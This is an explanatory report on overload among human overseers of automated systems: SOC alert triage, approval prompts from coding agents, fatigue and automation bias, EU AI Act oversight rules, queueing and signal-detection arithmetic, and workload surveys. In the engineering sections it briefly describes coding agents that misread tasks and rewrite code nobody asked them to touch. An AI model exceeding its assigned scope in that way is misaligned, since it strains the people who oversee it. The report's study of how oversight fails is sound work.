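# Cognitive load on the people who oversee automated systems in enterprises

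## What overseers do and how they become overloaded

Companies automate a large share of their daily work. Detectors monitor networks for intruders, workflow software routes invoices and customer requests, and AI agents (programs built on large language models that carry out multi-step tasks by calling other software) write code and change settings. Most of these systems send doubtful or risky cases to people, who decide what to do and are responsible for the result.

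Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a reviewer who is assigned to the job but no longer notices dangerous cases provides very little oversight. A high volume of cases is one reason a competent reviewer may stop noticing them.

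Overseers handle four kinds of work. An alert is a message from an automated detector that flags an event for a person to review. An approval prompt is a request from an AI agent or other system for a person's permission before it acts. An exception is a case that automation cannot settle and passes to a person, such as an invoice that matches no purchase order. Cross-tool reconciliation means combining and checking information held in separate systems that do not share it. No notification signals that reconciliation is needed, and it rarely has its own queue, because most of it happens while a person is handling an alert or an exception.

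### An analyst's shift

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, lists incident triage, analysis and response first among SOC functions.

Most SOCs sort their analysts into tiers. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Feizi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes four. Tier 1 analysts, often junior, triage alerts, making the first quick judgment about whether to close each one or investigate it further. Tier 2 analysts investigate what tier 1 escalates. Tier 3 analysts, the most experienced, handle major incidents and look for attackers that no detector has flagged. Tier 4 is the manager, whom other schemes don't number.

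An alert starts in a detector, such as an intrusion detection system that reads network traffic or a program that monitors a laptop. It goes to a security information and event management system (SIEM), which gathers logs and alerts from across the organisation and applies its own rules. Filters may remove duplicates and likely noise. The remaining alerts join a queue, where a tier 1 analyst picks each one up, gathers context, and either closes it with a written reason or escalates it. Triage also assigns a severity. In the reference model of *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic study of AI in SOCs, critical incidents then go to a dedicated response team. For the rest, escalation leads to a full investigation, containment of the attacker, recovery of the affected machines and a report.

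Most alerts never get that far, because attacks are so rare that even accurate detectors produce mostly false alarms. Some are false positives, raised when the activity the detector is meant to find has not happened. Others are benign triggers, which correctly match their rule but have a legitimate explanation. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) note that an analyst must check local context before dismissing a benign trigger, so even a harmless alert can take real work.

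The shift starts with a handover from the outgoing team. According to *Ask Me Anything* (2017), a paper on a chat assistant for security workers, the hard part is deciding which alerts to focus on, not getting them. Tier 1 analysts typically have little or no authority to act against a suspected attack, so they escalate it. Before going home, analysts at every level write up what they triaged, what they resolved and what is still open.

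*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts in a large university's SOC spent their shifts. Two doctoral students on the research team worked there as tier 1 analysts during a study of about fourteen months. A typical investigation started from a suspicious outside address. The analyst looked it up in several threat intelligence services, then searched the SIEM for the internal machine that had contacted it. The SIEM returned a network address, which the analyst took to a separate tool to learn which device had held it at that moment, and then to a device portal to learn whose device it was. Each lookup needed the answer from the one before, and the systems didn't exchange data, so analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and waiting. Judgment took a small fraction of the time. The study covered one site, where most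 of the analysts were students working 10 to 20 hours a week, and the proportions could well differ at a bank.

*Testing SOAR Tools in Use* (2022), a study of software that automates parts of an investigation, describes how analysts have to keep a hypothesis and every new finding in mind while searching different kinds of data in different interfaces. Logs don't record this mental effort.

### An engineer's day with agents

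A software engineer might have three coding agents working on separate tasks. One stops to ask permission to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), and the engineer glances at the command and approves it. Another has finished and left several hundred lines of code to review. The third is an exception, because it has misread its task and is rewriting a part of the program that nobody asked it to touch. By the time the engineer returns to the first agent, it has moved on, and the engineer has to work out again what it was doing and why.

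Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that they step in when an agent misunderstands the task, picks an unsuitable approach or changes more than they requested. Wu and colleagues also separate approving actions from reviewing code, since a command can delete data and a file read can expose secrets without leaving any trace in the finished code. Careful code review therefore cannot make up for an earlier careless approval. *ParallelPilot* (2026) reports on 14 developers who regularly run several sessions at once and describes their overhead, which includes context switching, monitoring, and working out where a session stood after an interruption.

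Engineers automate part of this supervision. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers describe having agents review other agents' code for several rounds before they look at it themselves. They also have agents handle routine coordination and call in a developer when needed. This leaves developers with fewer decisions, but probably harder ones, because the agents handle the easy cases. The answers Wu and colleagues collected fit this interpretation, since most developers reported a lighter workload but many still found supervision mentally demanding. These are self-reports from volunteers, so they cannot show how well anyone supervised.

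*The Accelerated Swivel Chair* (Bhasker, 2026), an opinion piece, describes the same pattern across enterprise software. For decades, companies bought integration tools so that staff would no longer have to move data between disconnected systems. Bhasker argues that AI systems put people back in that position at machine speed, and that the exceptions that reach them are urgent, poorly documented and often outside their field. Bhasker offers no measurements, but the description matches what the analysts at the university SOC did all day.

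### Different ways for attention to fail

People who write about tired reviewers use half a dozen terms, often interchangeably, though the terms describe different mechanisms. Suppose an analyst in the tenth hour of a night shift closes an alert about a real intrusion.

The cause may be cognitive load, the demand a task places on a person's limited working memory and attention. The analyst needed facts from four tools for the case, and by the fourth had forgotten a detail from the first. This could have happened to a rested person on the first alert of the morning.

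Overseers may also develop alert fatigue, a decline in attention to alerts after many that needed no action. For example, if the last two hundred alerts from the same rule needed no action, an analyst may expect the same of the next one, which is sensible most of the time. Approval fatigue is the same decline in attention to approval prompts, which people come to accept without reading.

A vigilance decrement is a decline in a person's ability to detect rare signals as a watch goes on. It can occur on a quiet night as well as a busy one because, as Gaube and colleagues point out, people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring. Decision fatigue is a proposed worsening of judgment after a long run of decisions. Researchers dispute whether the effect is real, but if it is, it would appear even in a queue where every alert was genuine.

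Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. Here the tool had scored the alert as low severity, and the analyst accepted the score. This can happen even when people aren't tired. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, describes flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots, without cross-checking, followed faulty prompts or failed to act on problems the system had missed.

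| Concept | Too much of what | Where the errors should cluster | Remedy it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive load | Work to hold in mind at once | Complex cases that span many tools, at any hour | Gather the evidence in one place beforehand |
| Alert or approval fatigue | False alarms and needless requests | Rules and prompts that hardly ever need action | Repair noisy rules; ask less often |
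| Vigilance decrement | Time on watch | Late in a watch, even a quiet one | Shorter watches, breaks, rotation |
| Decision fatigue | Choices | After many decisions of any kind | Fewer decisions per person; hard cases early |
| Automation bias | Trust | Wherever the tool itself is wrong | A first judgment made without the tool's verdict |

The remedies follow from the definitions, but only trials can show whether they work. A remedy for one problem can also make another worse. A tool that assembles the evidence and suggests a verdict reduces cognitive load but makes automation bias more likely. Removing false alarms leaves overseers with fewer alerts, which can lead to a vigilance decrement.

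Published definitions tend not to separate these mechanisms. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) defines alert fatigue as present when at least one of three quantities exceeds a site's tolerance. The first is the uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. The second is a false positive rate, defined here as the share of benign alerts that the analyst labels malicious, so it counts the analyst's mistakes and not the detector's. The third is the loss of decision quality, ΔQ(t) = Q(0) − Q(t), where Q(t) is the analyst's accuracy after time t on shift. But understaffing alone can leave alerts uninvestigated, and a vigilance decrement or decision fatigue would lower accuracy over a shift just as alert fatigue would. Exceeding all three limits is therefore good evidence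 that a security operations center has a problem, but gives little indication of which remedy it needs.

### Oversight as infrastructure

Gaube and colleagues call human oversight a layer of the safety and control infrastructure around an AI system. If that description is apt, overload is more an infrastructure risk than a personal failing.

An intrusion detector, a fraud rule, a filter against data leaks and an agent's approval gate look like four separate controls on a diagram, but they share a point of failure if all four rely on the same three people on shift. One missed alert is seldom decisive, since an attack usually sets off several. When Tsegai and colleagues replayed recorded data from a four-day attack scenario, 225 of the 1,247 alerts in their sample belonged to the attack, but 220 of those came from early scanning of a web server and only two from the step in which the attacker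 gained higher privileges. Repeated alerts also help little if one overloaded person handles all of them, because that person will tend to miss them together.

Analysts can also investigate only so many alerts. *SherAgent* (2026) reports hundreds of high-priority alerts a day even after filtering, with each high-severity alert taking an analyst 10 to 20 minutes. The paper proposes an automated investigator, so its case is stronger if analysts are overloaded. At that pace, an analyst working eight hours without a break could investigate 24 to 48 alerts. More than half of the 596 alerts sampled for the paper had no precedent to work from.

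Overload is hard to see from outside because a reviewer can keep pace by looking less closely, whereas an overloaded server slows down or drops requests and someone gets a call. Ndichu and colleagues list the usual coping habits: blanket suppression rules, skimming by severity, and relying on the tool's own scores. These habits all keep the queue short. The log records every closure and approval with a name and a time, just as it would after a careful look, so it shows that a person decided but gives little sign of how. A closed alert may get no further review.

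The comparison with cables under load is only a way of framing the problem, since there is no agreed unit for the load on an organisation's reviewers and no known failure rate for the oversight layer as a whole. It is also imperfect because people, unlike cables, notice strain, complain about it and change how they work. Managers or developers who study weeks of aggregate data may also catch a drift that the person reviewing the queue could not.

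### Why a person stays there

Organisations have practical reasons to accept these limits. Closing an alert often requires knowledge that isn't in any tool, such as which department runs odd software every quarter. Some actions are hard to undo, and pausing before them is easier than reversing them. Someone also has to answer for the outcome. At the university SOC, an analyst was responsible for each closed ticket, even when an AI system had supplied the reasoning. Bhasker objects that a human reviewer only relocates the machine's errors and adds new ones. That seems too strong as a general claim, but it does describe the case that Gaube and colleagues consider most serious, where the overseer is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do so, and everyone else believes the system is under control.

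The law is another reason to have human overseers. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. The World Economic Forum article notes that regulators do not accept a token human review as a way around this restriction.

The EU AI Act goes further for the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 of the same text requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority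 and support, to monitor the system's operation, and to keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

Neither article applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply to stand-alone uses such as employment, education and credit assessment from 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety legislation. Systems in use before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030.

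Most SOC work will stay outside these duties even then. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a set of worked examples that accompanies draft guidelines, does not class an AI system as high-risk if it only monitors a power grid's networks for cyber threats and alerts security staff. Software development is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses either. The articles will matter more to someone who handles exceptions from a hiring or credit system. However, neither article limits how many cases a reviewer may take in a day or sets a minimum time for each, unless "necessary support" is interpreted to require such limits. Article 14 does require two people to confirm a remote biometric identification, with some exceptions. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance.

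## Why alert volume defeats review: the arithmetic

Competent, rested and well-equipped reviewers can still miss most attacks if alerts arrive faster than they can judge them or if hardly any alert is worth opening. Four textbook models, from probability theory, the psychology of perception, queueing theory and economics, explain how this happens. A team can run all four on its own figures in a spreadsheet, but the models simplify a great deal, and some of their assumptions fail badly in a working SOC.

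### Base rates

Suppose a company's detector examines 1,000,000 events a day, 10 of which are attacks. It raises an alert for 90% of the attacks and 0.1% of the harmless events. Analysts then receive 9 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so about 0.9% of the alerts are real. Researchers who counted alerts in a working security operations center found that successful attacks made up an even smaller share. At ten minutes per alert, investigating the day's alerts in this example takes about 168 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts, which is nearly 19 hours of work for each real alert.

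Bayes' theorem gives the general formula. With I for an intrusion and A for an alert,

P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) ÷ [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

Here P(I) is the base rate, the share of all events that are harmful. P(A | I) is the detection rate, and P(A | not I) is the false positive rate. The formula distinguishes only attacks from non-attacks, so benign triggers count as false positives. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alert by the detector's accuracy while ignoring P(I). People who hear that a detector wrongly flags only one harmless event in a thousand tend to assume that its alerts are nearly always right.

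In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied the fallacy, already familiar from medical testing, to computer security. In his example, a site with a few dozen users produces 1,000,000 log records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real. The detection rate matters much less. At the lower false positive rate, catching only 70% of intrusions would reduce the share of real alarms from 66% to 58%.

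The same holds for the company with 1,009 alerts. Perfect detection would give it 10 real alerts in 1,010, an improvement no analyst would notice. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold would give 9 in 109. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could flag only about one harmless event in 111,000. But the absence of an alert is very good evidence that an event is safe, since only one of the 998,991 events without an alert is an attack.

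Accuracy, the percentage of events a detector classifies correctly, hides this problem. The company's detector is 99.9% accurate, but one that never raised an alert would be 99.999% accurate. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, rejects accuracy as a measure of detectors because correctly ignoring a harmless packet of network data has no value, and such packets vastly outnumber the rest. He also calculates how many analysts typical research detectors would need. A large network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day takes in about 120 million packets an hour. If a detector wrongly flags 0.37% of them and an analyst clears 12 alerts an hour, the network needs nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift.

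Erbacher means his figure only as an order of magnitude, but even that is probably too high for practice. He counts every flagged packet as a separate alert, although a single connection can contain thousands of packets and software can group them. He accepts that the problem shrinks when a detector works on whole sessions. His figure is more useful as an argument against publishing detectors with a "low" false positive rate of that size than as a payroll forecast.

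Bayes' theorem can be used to calculate what share of alerts are real, but not how people will react to them. Axelsson believed that a low share of real alarms would "teach" a security officer to ignore all of them, even when there was time to investigate every one. He found no experiments on this in computer security and relied on research into control rooms in places such as power stations, paper mills and ships. That research suggested that most operators would have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings were false. Later laboratory experiments have tested the idea on security alerts.

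### The analyst's threshold

Signal detection theory describes how people separate real signals from similar-looking noise. An analyst judges how suspicious each alert looks. Real attacks look more suspicious than false alarms on average, but the two overlap. The simplest form of the theory represents their suspicion levels as two bell curves of equal width. The analyst escalates alerts above a certain level of suspicion and closes the rest.

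Two numbers summarise the analyst's performance. Sensitivity, written d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations, so it measures how well the analyst can tell attacks from harmless events. The criterion, c, is the level of suspicion at which the analyst starts to escalate, measured from the midpoint between the peaks. If H is the catch rate and F is the share of harmless alerts that the analyst escalates, then

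d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

An analyst with a d' of 2 and a neutral criterion of 0 catches 84% of attacks and escalates 16% of harmless alerts. If the criterion rises to 1, the analyst catches 50% of attacks and escalates about 2% of harmless alerts. The analyst can still tell attacks from harmless alerts as well as before, but now needs stronger evidence to escalate.

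In the queue of 1,009 alerts, the neutral analyst escalates about 8 real alerts and 159 harmless ones. The stricter analyst escalates 4 or 5 real alerts and 23 harmless ones. Tier 2 would probably prefer the stricter analyst, whose escalations are real about one time in six instead of one in 22. But the stricter analyst also closes three more attacks than the neutral one, and nobody notices them that day.

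Rarity by itself justifies part of this shift. The criterion that minimises the total cost of errors is

c = (1 ÷ d') × ln[(harmless alerts ÷ real alerts) × (cost of a needless escalation ÷ cost of a miss)]

With 111 harmless alerts for each real one, a criterion of 0 makes sense only if a missed attack costs 111 times as much as a needless escalation. A criterion of 1 is right if a missed attack costs about 15 times as much. So an analyst who closes half of all real alerts may be applying a reasonable rule but underestimating the cost of a miss, rather than being tired or careless.

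Exhaustion or a lack of information would make both kinds of error more common, whereas a change of criterion reduces one and increases the other. If d' fell from 2 to 1 while the criterion stayed at 0, the catch rate would fall to 69% and needless escalations would rise to 31%. A manager therefore needs both rates to tell which has happened. The rate of needless escalations is easy to get from tier 2, but to measure the catch rate, someone has to reopen closed alerts and find the attacks among them.

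Some cases are also harder to judge than others. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, includes simulated human reviewers who wrongly refuse 3% of the legitimate payments that reach them. They stop 85% of account takeovers, which leave traces on the device, but only 55% of social-engineering scams, in which the victim authorises the payment. Those rates correspond to a d' of about 2.9 for takeovers and 2.0 for scams. Urging the reviewers to be more suspicious would stop more scams but also block more legitimate payments. The rates are assumptions built into the simulator, so they illustrate the problem but aren't evidence about real reviewers.

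### Queues

Both models so far assume that someone looks at every alert. Queueing theory deals with whether anyone gets to it in time. Its simplest model, M/M/1, has one server, random arrivals and random service times. If alerts arrive at an average rate λ and the analyst clears them at an average rate μ, the mean wait before the analyst opens an alert is

W = λ ÷ [μ × (μ − λ)]

As the arrival rate λ approaches the analyst's capacity μ, the gap between them in the denominator shrinks towards zero, and the wait grows much faster than the workload. The table applies the formula to an analyst who clears 6 alerts an hour. Its last column uses a threshold of 48 minutes, the average time attackers take to move from the first machine to others, according to a figure from the security company CrowdStrike in SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026).

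| Alerts arriving per hour | Share of time the analyst is busy | Mean wait | Alerts that wait over 48 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 10 minutes | 5% |
| 4 | 67% | 20 minutes | 13% |
| 5 | 83% | 50 minutes | 37% |
| 5.7 | 95% | 3 hours 10 minutes | 75% |
| 6 or more | 100% | Grows without limit | Approaches all |

A 14% increase in volume, from 5 to 5.7 alerts an hour, nearly quadruples the wait. A team that has coped for years can fall hours behind after someone switches on one more detection rule. These waits are long-run averages, and a queue that starts the week empty takes many shifts to reach the longer waits.

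Pooling analysts shortens waits. If five such analysts share one queue that receives 25 alerts an hour, each is busy 83% of the time, but the mean wait is about 7 minutes instead of 50, because an alert waits only when all five are busy. Pooling does not raise the team's maximum of 30 alerts an hour.

In a paper on alert review, SANS Institute, a security training organisation, calculates the staff time needed to check every alert. A mid-sized organisation receives 4,500 alerts a day, and spending ten minutes on each takes 750 hours, or about 94 eight-hour shifts without breaks. TandemTrace sponsored the paper, which uses the company's AI-assisted platform as its example.

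The sum is right, but 94 is a poor estimate of the staff such an organisation needs. It is too low in one respect, because the queue keeps growing when analysts are busy every minute. Keeping them busy 83% of the time would take about 113 shifts. The larger error makes the estimate too high, because few SOCs spend ten minutes on every alert. *PCAM* (Chen, Duncklee and colleagues, 2022), a paper on managing alerts, quotes a report that banks receive over 100,000 alerts a day. At ten minutes each, a bank would need more than 2,000 analysts a day for triage alone. Banks presumably close most of these alerts automatically or leave them unread.

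Records from an actual SOC give a more useful comparison. *Machine Learning and Optimization Framework for Efficient Alert Management* (Ghadermazi, Shah and Jajodia, 2024) uses a week of the SOC's incoming alert messages. The first day brought 4,481, almost exactly the number in the SANS example. About 10% were irrelevant or duplicates, and another 35% were redundant, for instance because analysts had recently investigated the same thing. That left 2,484 alerts. When the simulation assigned alerts to analysts in turn, which is the usual practice, a first inspection took 4.4 minutes on average. The day's alerts therefore required about 23 shifts, a quarter of the SANS figure. The comparison excludes further work on alerts that analysts escalate, which can take hours or days each.

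This SOC did not have even 23 shifts available. In one eight-hour shift, 931 alerts were waiting for five analysts. They required 2,793 minutes of work at three minutes each, which is the time for an alert that perfectly suits the analyst's skills, but the analysts had only 2,400 minutes between them. Ghadermazi and colleagues then simulated a week with ten analysts. Under the usual practice, the backlog grew from 851 alerts after the first day to 4,757 after the seventh. Their method, which groups similar alerts and assigns each group to analysts with matching skills, reduced the final backlog to 1,871. The backlog still grew every day, as the theory predicts whenever arrivals exceed capacity.

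Researchers have built more detailed staffing models on this basis. *Understanding Tradeoffs Between Throughput, Quality, and Cost of Alert Analysis* (Shah, Ganesan and colleagues, 2019) combines a simulated queue with an optimiser that weighs speed, quality and the staffing budget, with quality depending on the mix of junior and senior analysts. A follow-up, *An Outsourcing Model for Alert Analysis in a Cybersecurity Operations Center* (Shah, Ganesan and colleagues, 2020), models a SOC that hires analysts by the hour, each with a speed, an error rate and a price. The client's contract sets a deadline for each batch of alerts and a maximum share of real attacks that analysts may wrongly dismiss. The optimiser searches for the cheapest team that meets both limits. The exact solution can take days to compute, but a two-step version finds a team in under a second at a cost within 1% of the exact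 solution's.

These models are useful for planning a rota, and unlike the SANS sum, they show that a team can meet its deadlines and still do bad work. They are less informative about overload itself. In the outsourcing model, faster analysts are also more accurate and more expensive, so the model covers differences between people but not what happens when one person has to hurry. Shah and colleagues cap each hire at 12 hours, on the advice of SOC operators, and remark that quality work may be unrealistic beyond some number of hours, but their model includes no decline in quality before the cap.

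### When ignoring an alert is rational

If analysts cannot open everything, they have to leave some alerts closed, and economics offers a rule for which ones. Investigating an alert pays only if

p × L > C

where p is the probability that the alert signals real harm, L is the loss that an investigation would prevent and C is the cost of looking. Neglect is rational when the left side is smaller.

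With the 1,009 alerts from before, p is 0.9%. If an analyst's time costs $60 an hour, a ten-minute investigation costs $10, and it is worthwhile if catching a real attack would prevent a loss of more than about $1,120. Erbacher quotes $3.92 million as the average cost of a successful attack. At that cost, an alert is worth investigating even if its chance of being real is 1 in 392,000. By these figures, the company should investigate every alert and buy more detectors.

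Few companies do this, and negligence isn't the only reason. L is usually much smaller than the headline cost of a breach, because many real attacks would have failed anyway and others will set off further alerts. C is also larger than the wage, because a team can't add staff in the middle of a shift, so opening one alert means leaving another unopened. Five analysts at ten minutes an alert can open 240 of the 1,009. If they chose at random, they would see about 2 of the 9 real ones. It makes more sense to rank alerts by p × L for each minute of work and start at the top, but that still leaves hundreds unopened that would each have been worth far more than $10. Skipping them is rational for the analyst on shift, but the same figures give the company a reason to hire more people or repair the rules.

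The analyst's incentives may also differ from the company's. The analyst does the work and may get the blame, while the employer and its customers bear most of the loss. An analyst may therefore neglect more alerts than the employer would want, or escalate far too many if the blame is severe.

Estimating p is also difficult. After 200 harmless alerts in a row from the same rule, an analyst can conclude only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1.5% of its alerts are real. If 1.5% are real and each review costs $10, skipping an alert makes sense only when the possible loss is below about $670. Two hundred harmless alerts may well be enough to justify ignoring a rule about unapproved browser extensions, but no analyst could ever gather enough experience to justify ignoring one that detects someone copying the customer database.

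There are other policies between opening every alert and opening none. Acting on every signal is expensive because so many are false, and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies, which govern how long a company waits before it responds to a signal. Waiting can help because an attacker will often trigger more signals, each of which raises p, but it also gives the attacker more time.

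### Where the assumptions fail

In the M/M/1 formula, μ, the rate at which an analyst clears alerts, is constant. In the SOC that Ghadermazi and colleagues studied, a first inspection took from 3 minutes, when the analyst's skills matched the alert, to 6 minutes, when the analyst had none of the relevant skills. The same analyst could therefore clear between 10 and 20 alerts an hour, depending on which alerts came up.

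A team's capacity also changes over longer periods. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (2026) estimates the capacity of a team that fixes software vulnerabilities from when jobs opened and closed, and compares the estimates with the organisation's records. In those records, about 120 active people completed 33 jobs a day in the first 48 weeks, and about 103 people completed 15 a day from week 72 on. Staff numbers fell by 14%, but output fell by more than half. The jobs may have become harder, or fewer may have needed doing, and fixing vulnerabilities is different work from triage. Still, a manager who had estimated capacity from the number of staff would have been very wrong.

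A long queue could tire the analyst, and the resulting slowdown would make the queue longer. Suppose each alert then takes 11 minutes instead of 10. At 5 arrivals an hour, the mean wait rises from 50 minutes to 2 hours. At 5.7 arrivals an hour, the analyst can no longer keep up, and the mean wait, about 3 hours at the original pace, grows without limit. The same 10% slowdown would hardly matter to a team with spare time. Analysts may not slow down like this, however. Ndichu and colleagues support their claim that constant false positives reduce decision quality with analysts' own perceptions and reports from practitioners, which are weak evidence for the size of any effect.

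Analysts may also respond to overload by working faster. An analyst who spends 8 minutes on each alert instead of 10, at 5.7 arrivals an hour, cuts the mean wait from over 3 hours to 25 minutes. But if the shorter review lowers d' from 2 to 1.5, the catch rate falls from 84% to 77% and needless escalations rise from 16% to 23%. A dashboard that tracks waiting times would show this as a large improvement. The queueing model alone does not account for trading accuracy for speed, though this may be the most common response to overload.

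Alerts don't arrive independently of each other either. One misconfigured server or one scan of the network can set off hundreds within minutes. Kingman's formula, an approximation for more general queues, shows what uneven arrivals cost:

W ≈ [ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)] × [(a² + s²) ÷ 2] × τ

Here ρ is the share of time the analyst is busy and τ is the mean time per alert. The terms a and s measure the irregularity of the gaps between arrivals and of the service times, respectively, each as a standard deviation divided by its mean. In M/M/1 both are 1. If a doubles to 2 while the analyst still receives 5 alerts an hour, the mean wait rises from 50 minutes to just over 2 hours. The formula still assumes that each gap is independent of the one before, which is untrue of a burst. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) attributes overload to the timing of arrivals rather than the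 content of single alerts, and tries to forecast the peaks so that a SOC can call in more analysts beforehand. An adversary can also raise the load on purpose, which no forecast based on ordinary traffic will anticipate.

Dependence between alerts can also help. A hundred alerts with one cause may need only one investigation, so the 1,009 alerts in the example could require far fewer decisions. An attack that sets off several alerts also gives analysts several chances to catch it. If analysts have a 50% chance of correctly escalating each alert and their judgments are independent, three alerts raise the chance of catching the attack to 88%. But if the analyst who dismisses the first alert closes the other two for the same reason, the chance stays at 50%.

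## How workload and fatigue are measured in security operations

To apply these models to a working team, a manager needs to know how often analysts catch real attacks and how that rate changes as work piles up. Most SOCs probably don't know either. Analysts' own ratings, sensor readings and counts from the ticketing system are much easier to get, but they measure other things, such as how hard the work felt or how much of it got done.

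### Ratings of workload

The usual questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (TLX), which researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center developed in the 1980s. After finishing a task, a person rates six aspects of it: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Each scale runs from 0 to 100 in steps of 5, and a higher number means a heavier load. The performance scale therefore runs from perfect at 0 to failure at 100, which first-time users easily get wrong.

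Suppose an analyst rates a shift 80, 10, 60, 40, 75 and 55, in that order. The raw score is the plain average:

(80 + 10 + 60 + 40 + 75 + 55) ÷ 6 = 53.3

The original version adds weights. The analyst goes through the 15 possible pairs of aspects and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. Say mental demand wins five times, effort four, time pressure three, frustration two, performance once and physical demand never. The weighted score is then

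(5 × 80 + 4 × 75 + 3 × 60 + 2 × 55 + 1 × 40 + 0 × 10) ÷ 15 = 68.7

The ratings are identical, but the score is 15 points higher, so a raw score from one study and a weighted score from another aren't comparable. *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) notes that most researchers now use the raw version, because weighting takes time and has no clear benefit. The raw version has a small drawback for desk work, since the physical item lowers the average. Without that item, this analyst would score 62.

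Neither version of the TLX has a cutoff for excessive workload, so a score of 53.3 can't show that a shift was overloaded. It can be compared with the same analyst's score on a quieter shift or with a different console. The TLX also measures how the work felt, not how well the analyst did it. An analyst who starts skimming may find the shift easier and give it a lower score. In one laboratory experiment on alert review, precision fell while TLX scores did not change.

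Kuo and colleagues tried to forecast TLX scores before anyone does the work. They had 162 people draft emails, shop on a website or talk with an AI agent, and had AI agents estimate the scores for the same tasks. The estimates came closest to the human ratings when an agent adopted a human persona and carried out the task, but agents and people reacted to different sources of load. None of the tasks resembled triage. For now, a SOC could perhaps use such forecasts to compare two console designs, but not to set anyone's workload.

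### The NSA's stress survey

The US National Security Agency (NSA) has used the TLX with working operators. Dykstra and Paul's *Cyber Operations Stress Survey (COSS)* describes a two-page form that operators fill in just before and just after an operation. On the first page, operators rate their fatigue and frustration. The second page repeats both ratings and adds the other TLX items and a rating of how well the team worked together.

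The fatigue question comes from the Samn-Perelli scale, which the US Air Force developed to measure how tired pilots were before a flight. It has seven descriptions, from "fully alert, wide awake" to "exhausted, unable to function effectively", which Dykstra and Paul placed along a 20-point line. Asking twice lets them compare each operator with his or her own starting point, which matters because some people arrive tired. (The sample form in the paper has the word "before" in both fatigue questions, so anyone who copies it should correct the second.)

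At four NSA sites, 126 operators completed 361 surveys. The average operation lasted 5.12 hours. Fatigue rose by 16% and frustration by 12%. The mean raw TLX workload score was 44.55. The statistical tests treat each survey as if it came from a different person, although operators completed an average of nearly three each. The increases were large enough that they would probably remain statistically significant after correcting for this.

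Scores did not differ significantly between the sites, which Dykstra and Paul take as a sign that the survey is reliable. This is weak evidence, because a survey too crude to detect a difference would give the same result. Unexpectedly, the performance item had almost no correlation with mental demand, time pressure or effort. Dykstra and Paul suggest that operators rate themselves differently where failure is unacceptable. Their form also rates this item from very low to very high success, which reverses the standard scale. Unless they corrected for this in scoring, greater success would have raised the workload score.

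To check their result against other work, Dykstra and Paul collected raw TLX scores from earlier studies of cyber defence.

| Task | Mean raw TLX | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Incident response in a simulator | 56.94 | 21.4 |
| Triage of network alerts | 51.94 | 14.2 |
| NSA tactical operations | 44.55 | 28.1 |
| Escalated incidents | 40.04 | 11.6 |

The paper concludes that its score is in line with the others, but with a standard deviation of 28, almost any score would have been. The comparison between triage and escalation is more interesting because it suggests that quick first judgments feel more demanding than the longer investigations that follow. However, the paper's literature review says the same study found that workload increased from triage to escalation. The scores and the description can't both be right, so I would not base a staffing plan on the difference.

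The larger problem with applying these results to a SOC is that the operators ran tactical operations, which means they used cyber tools to achieve a specific effect on a network, as a penetration tester does. Unlike an alert queue, such an operation has a goal and an end. Dykstra and Paul also note that defensive work usually involves little time pressure outside a crisis. An eight-hour triage shift might be more or less tiring than these operations, or tiring in a different way.

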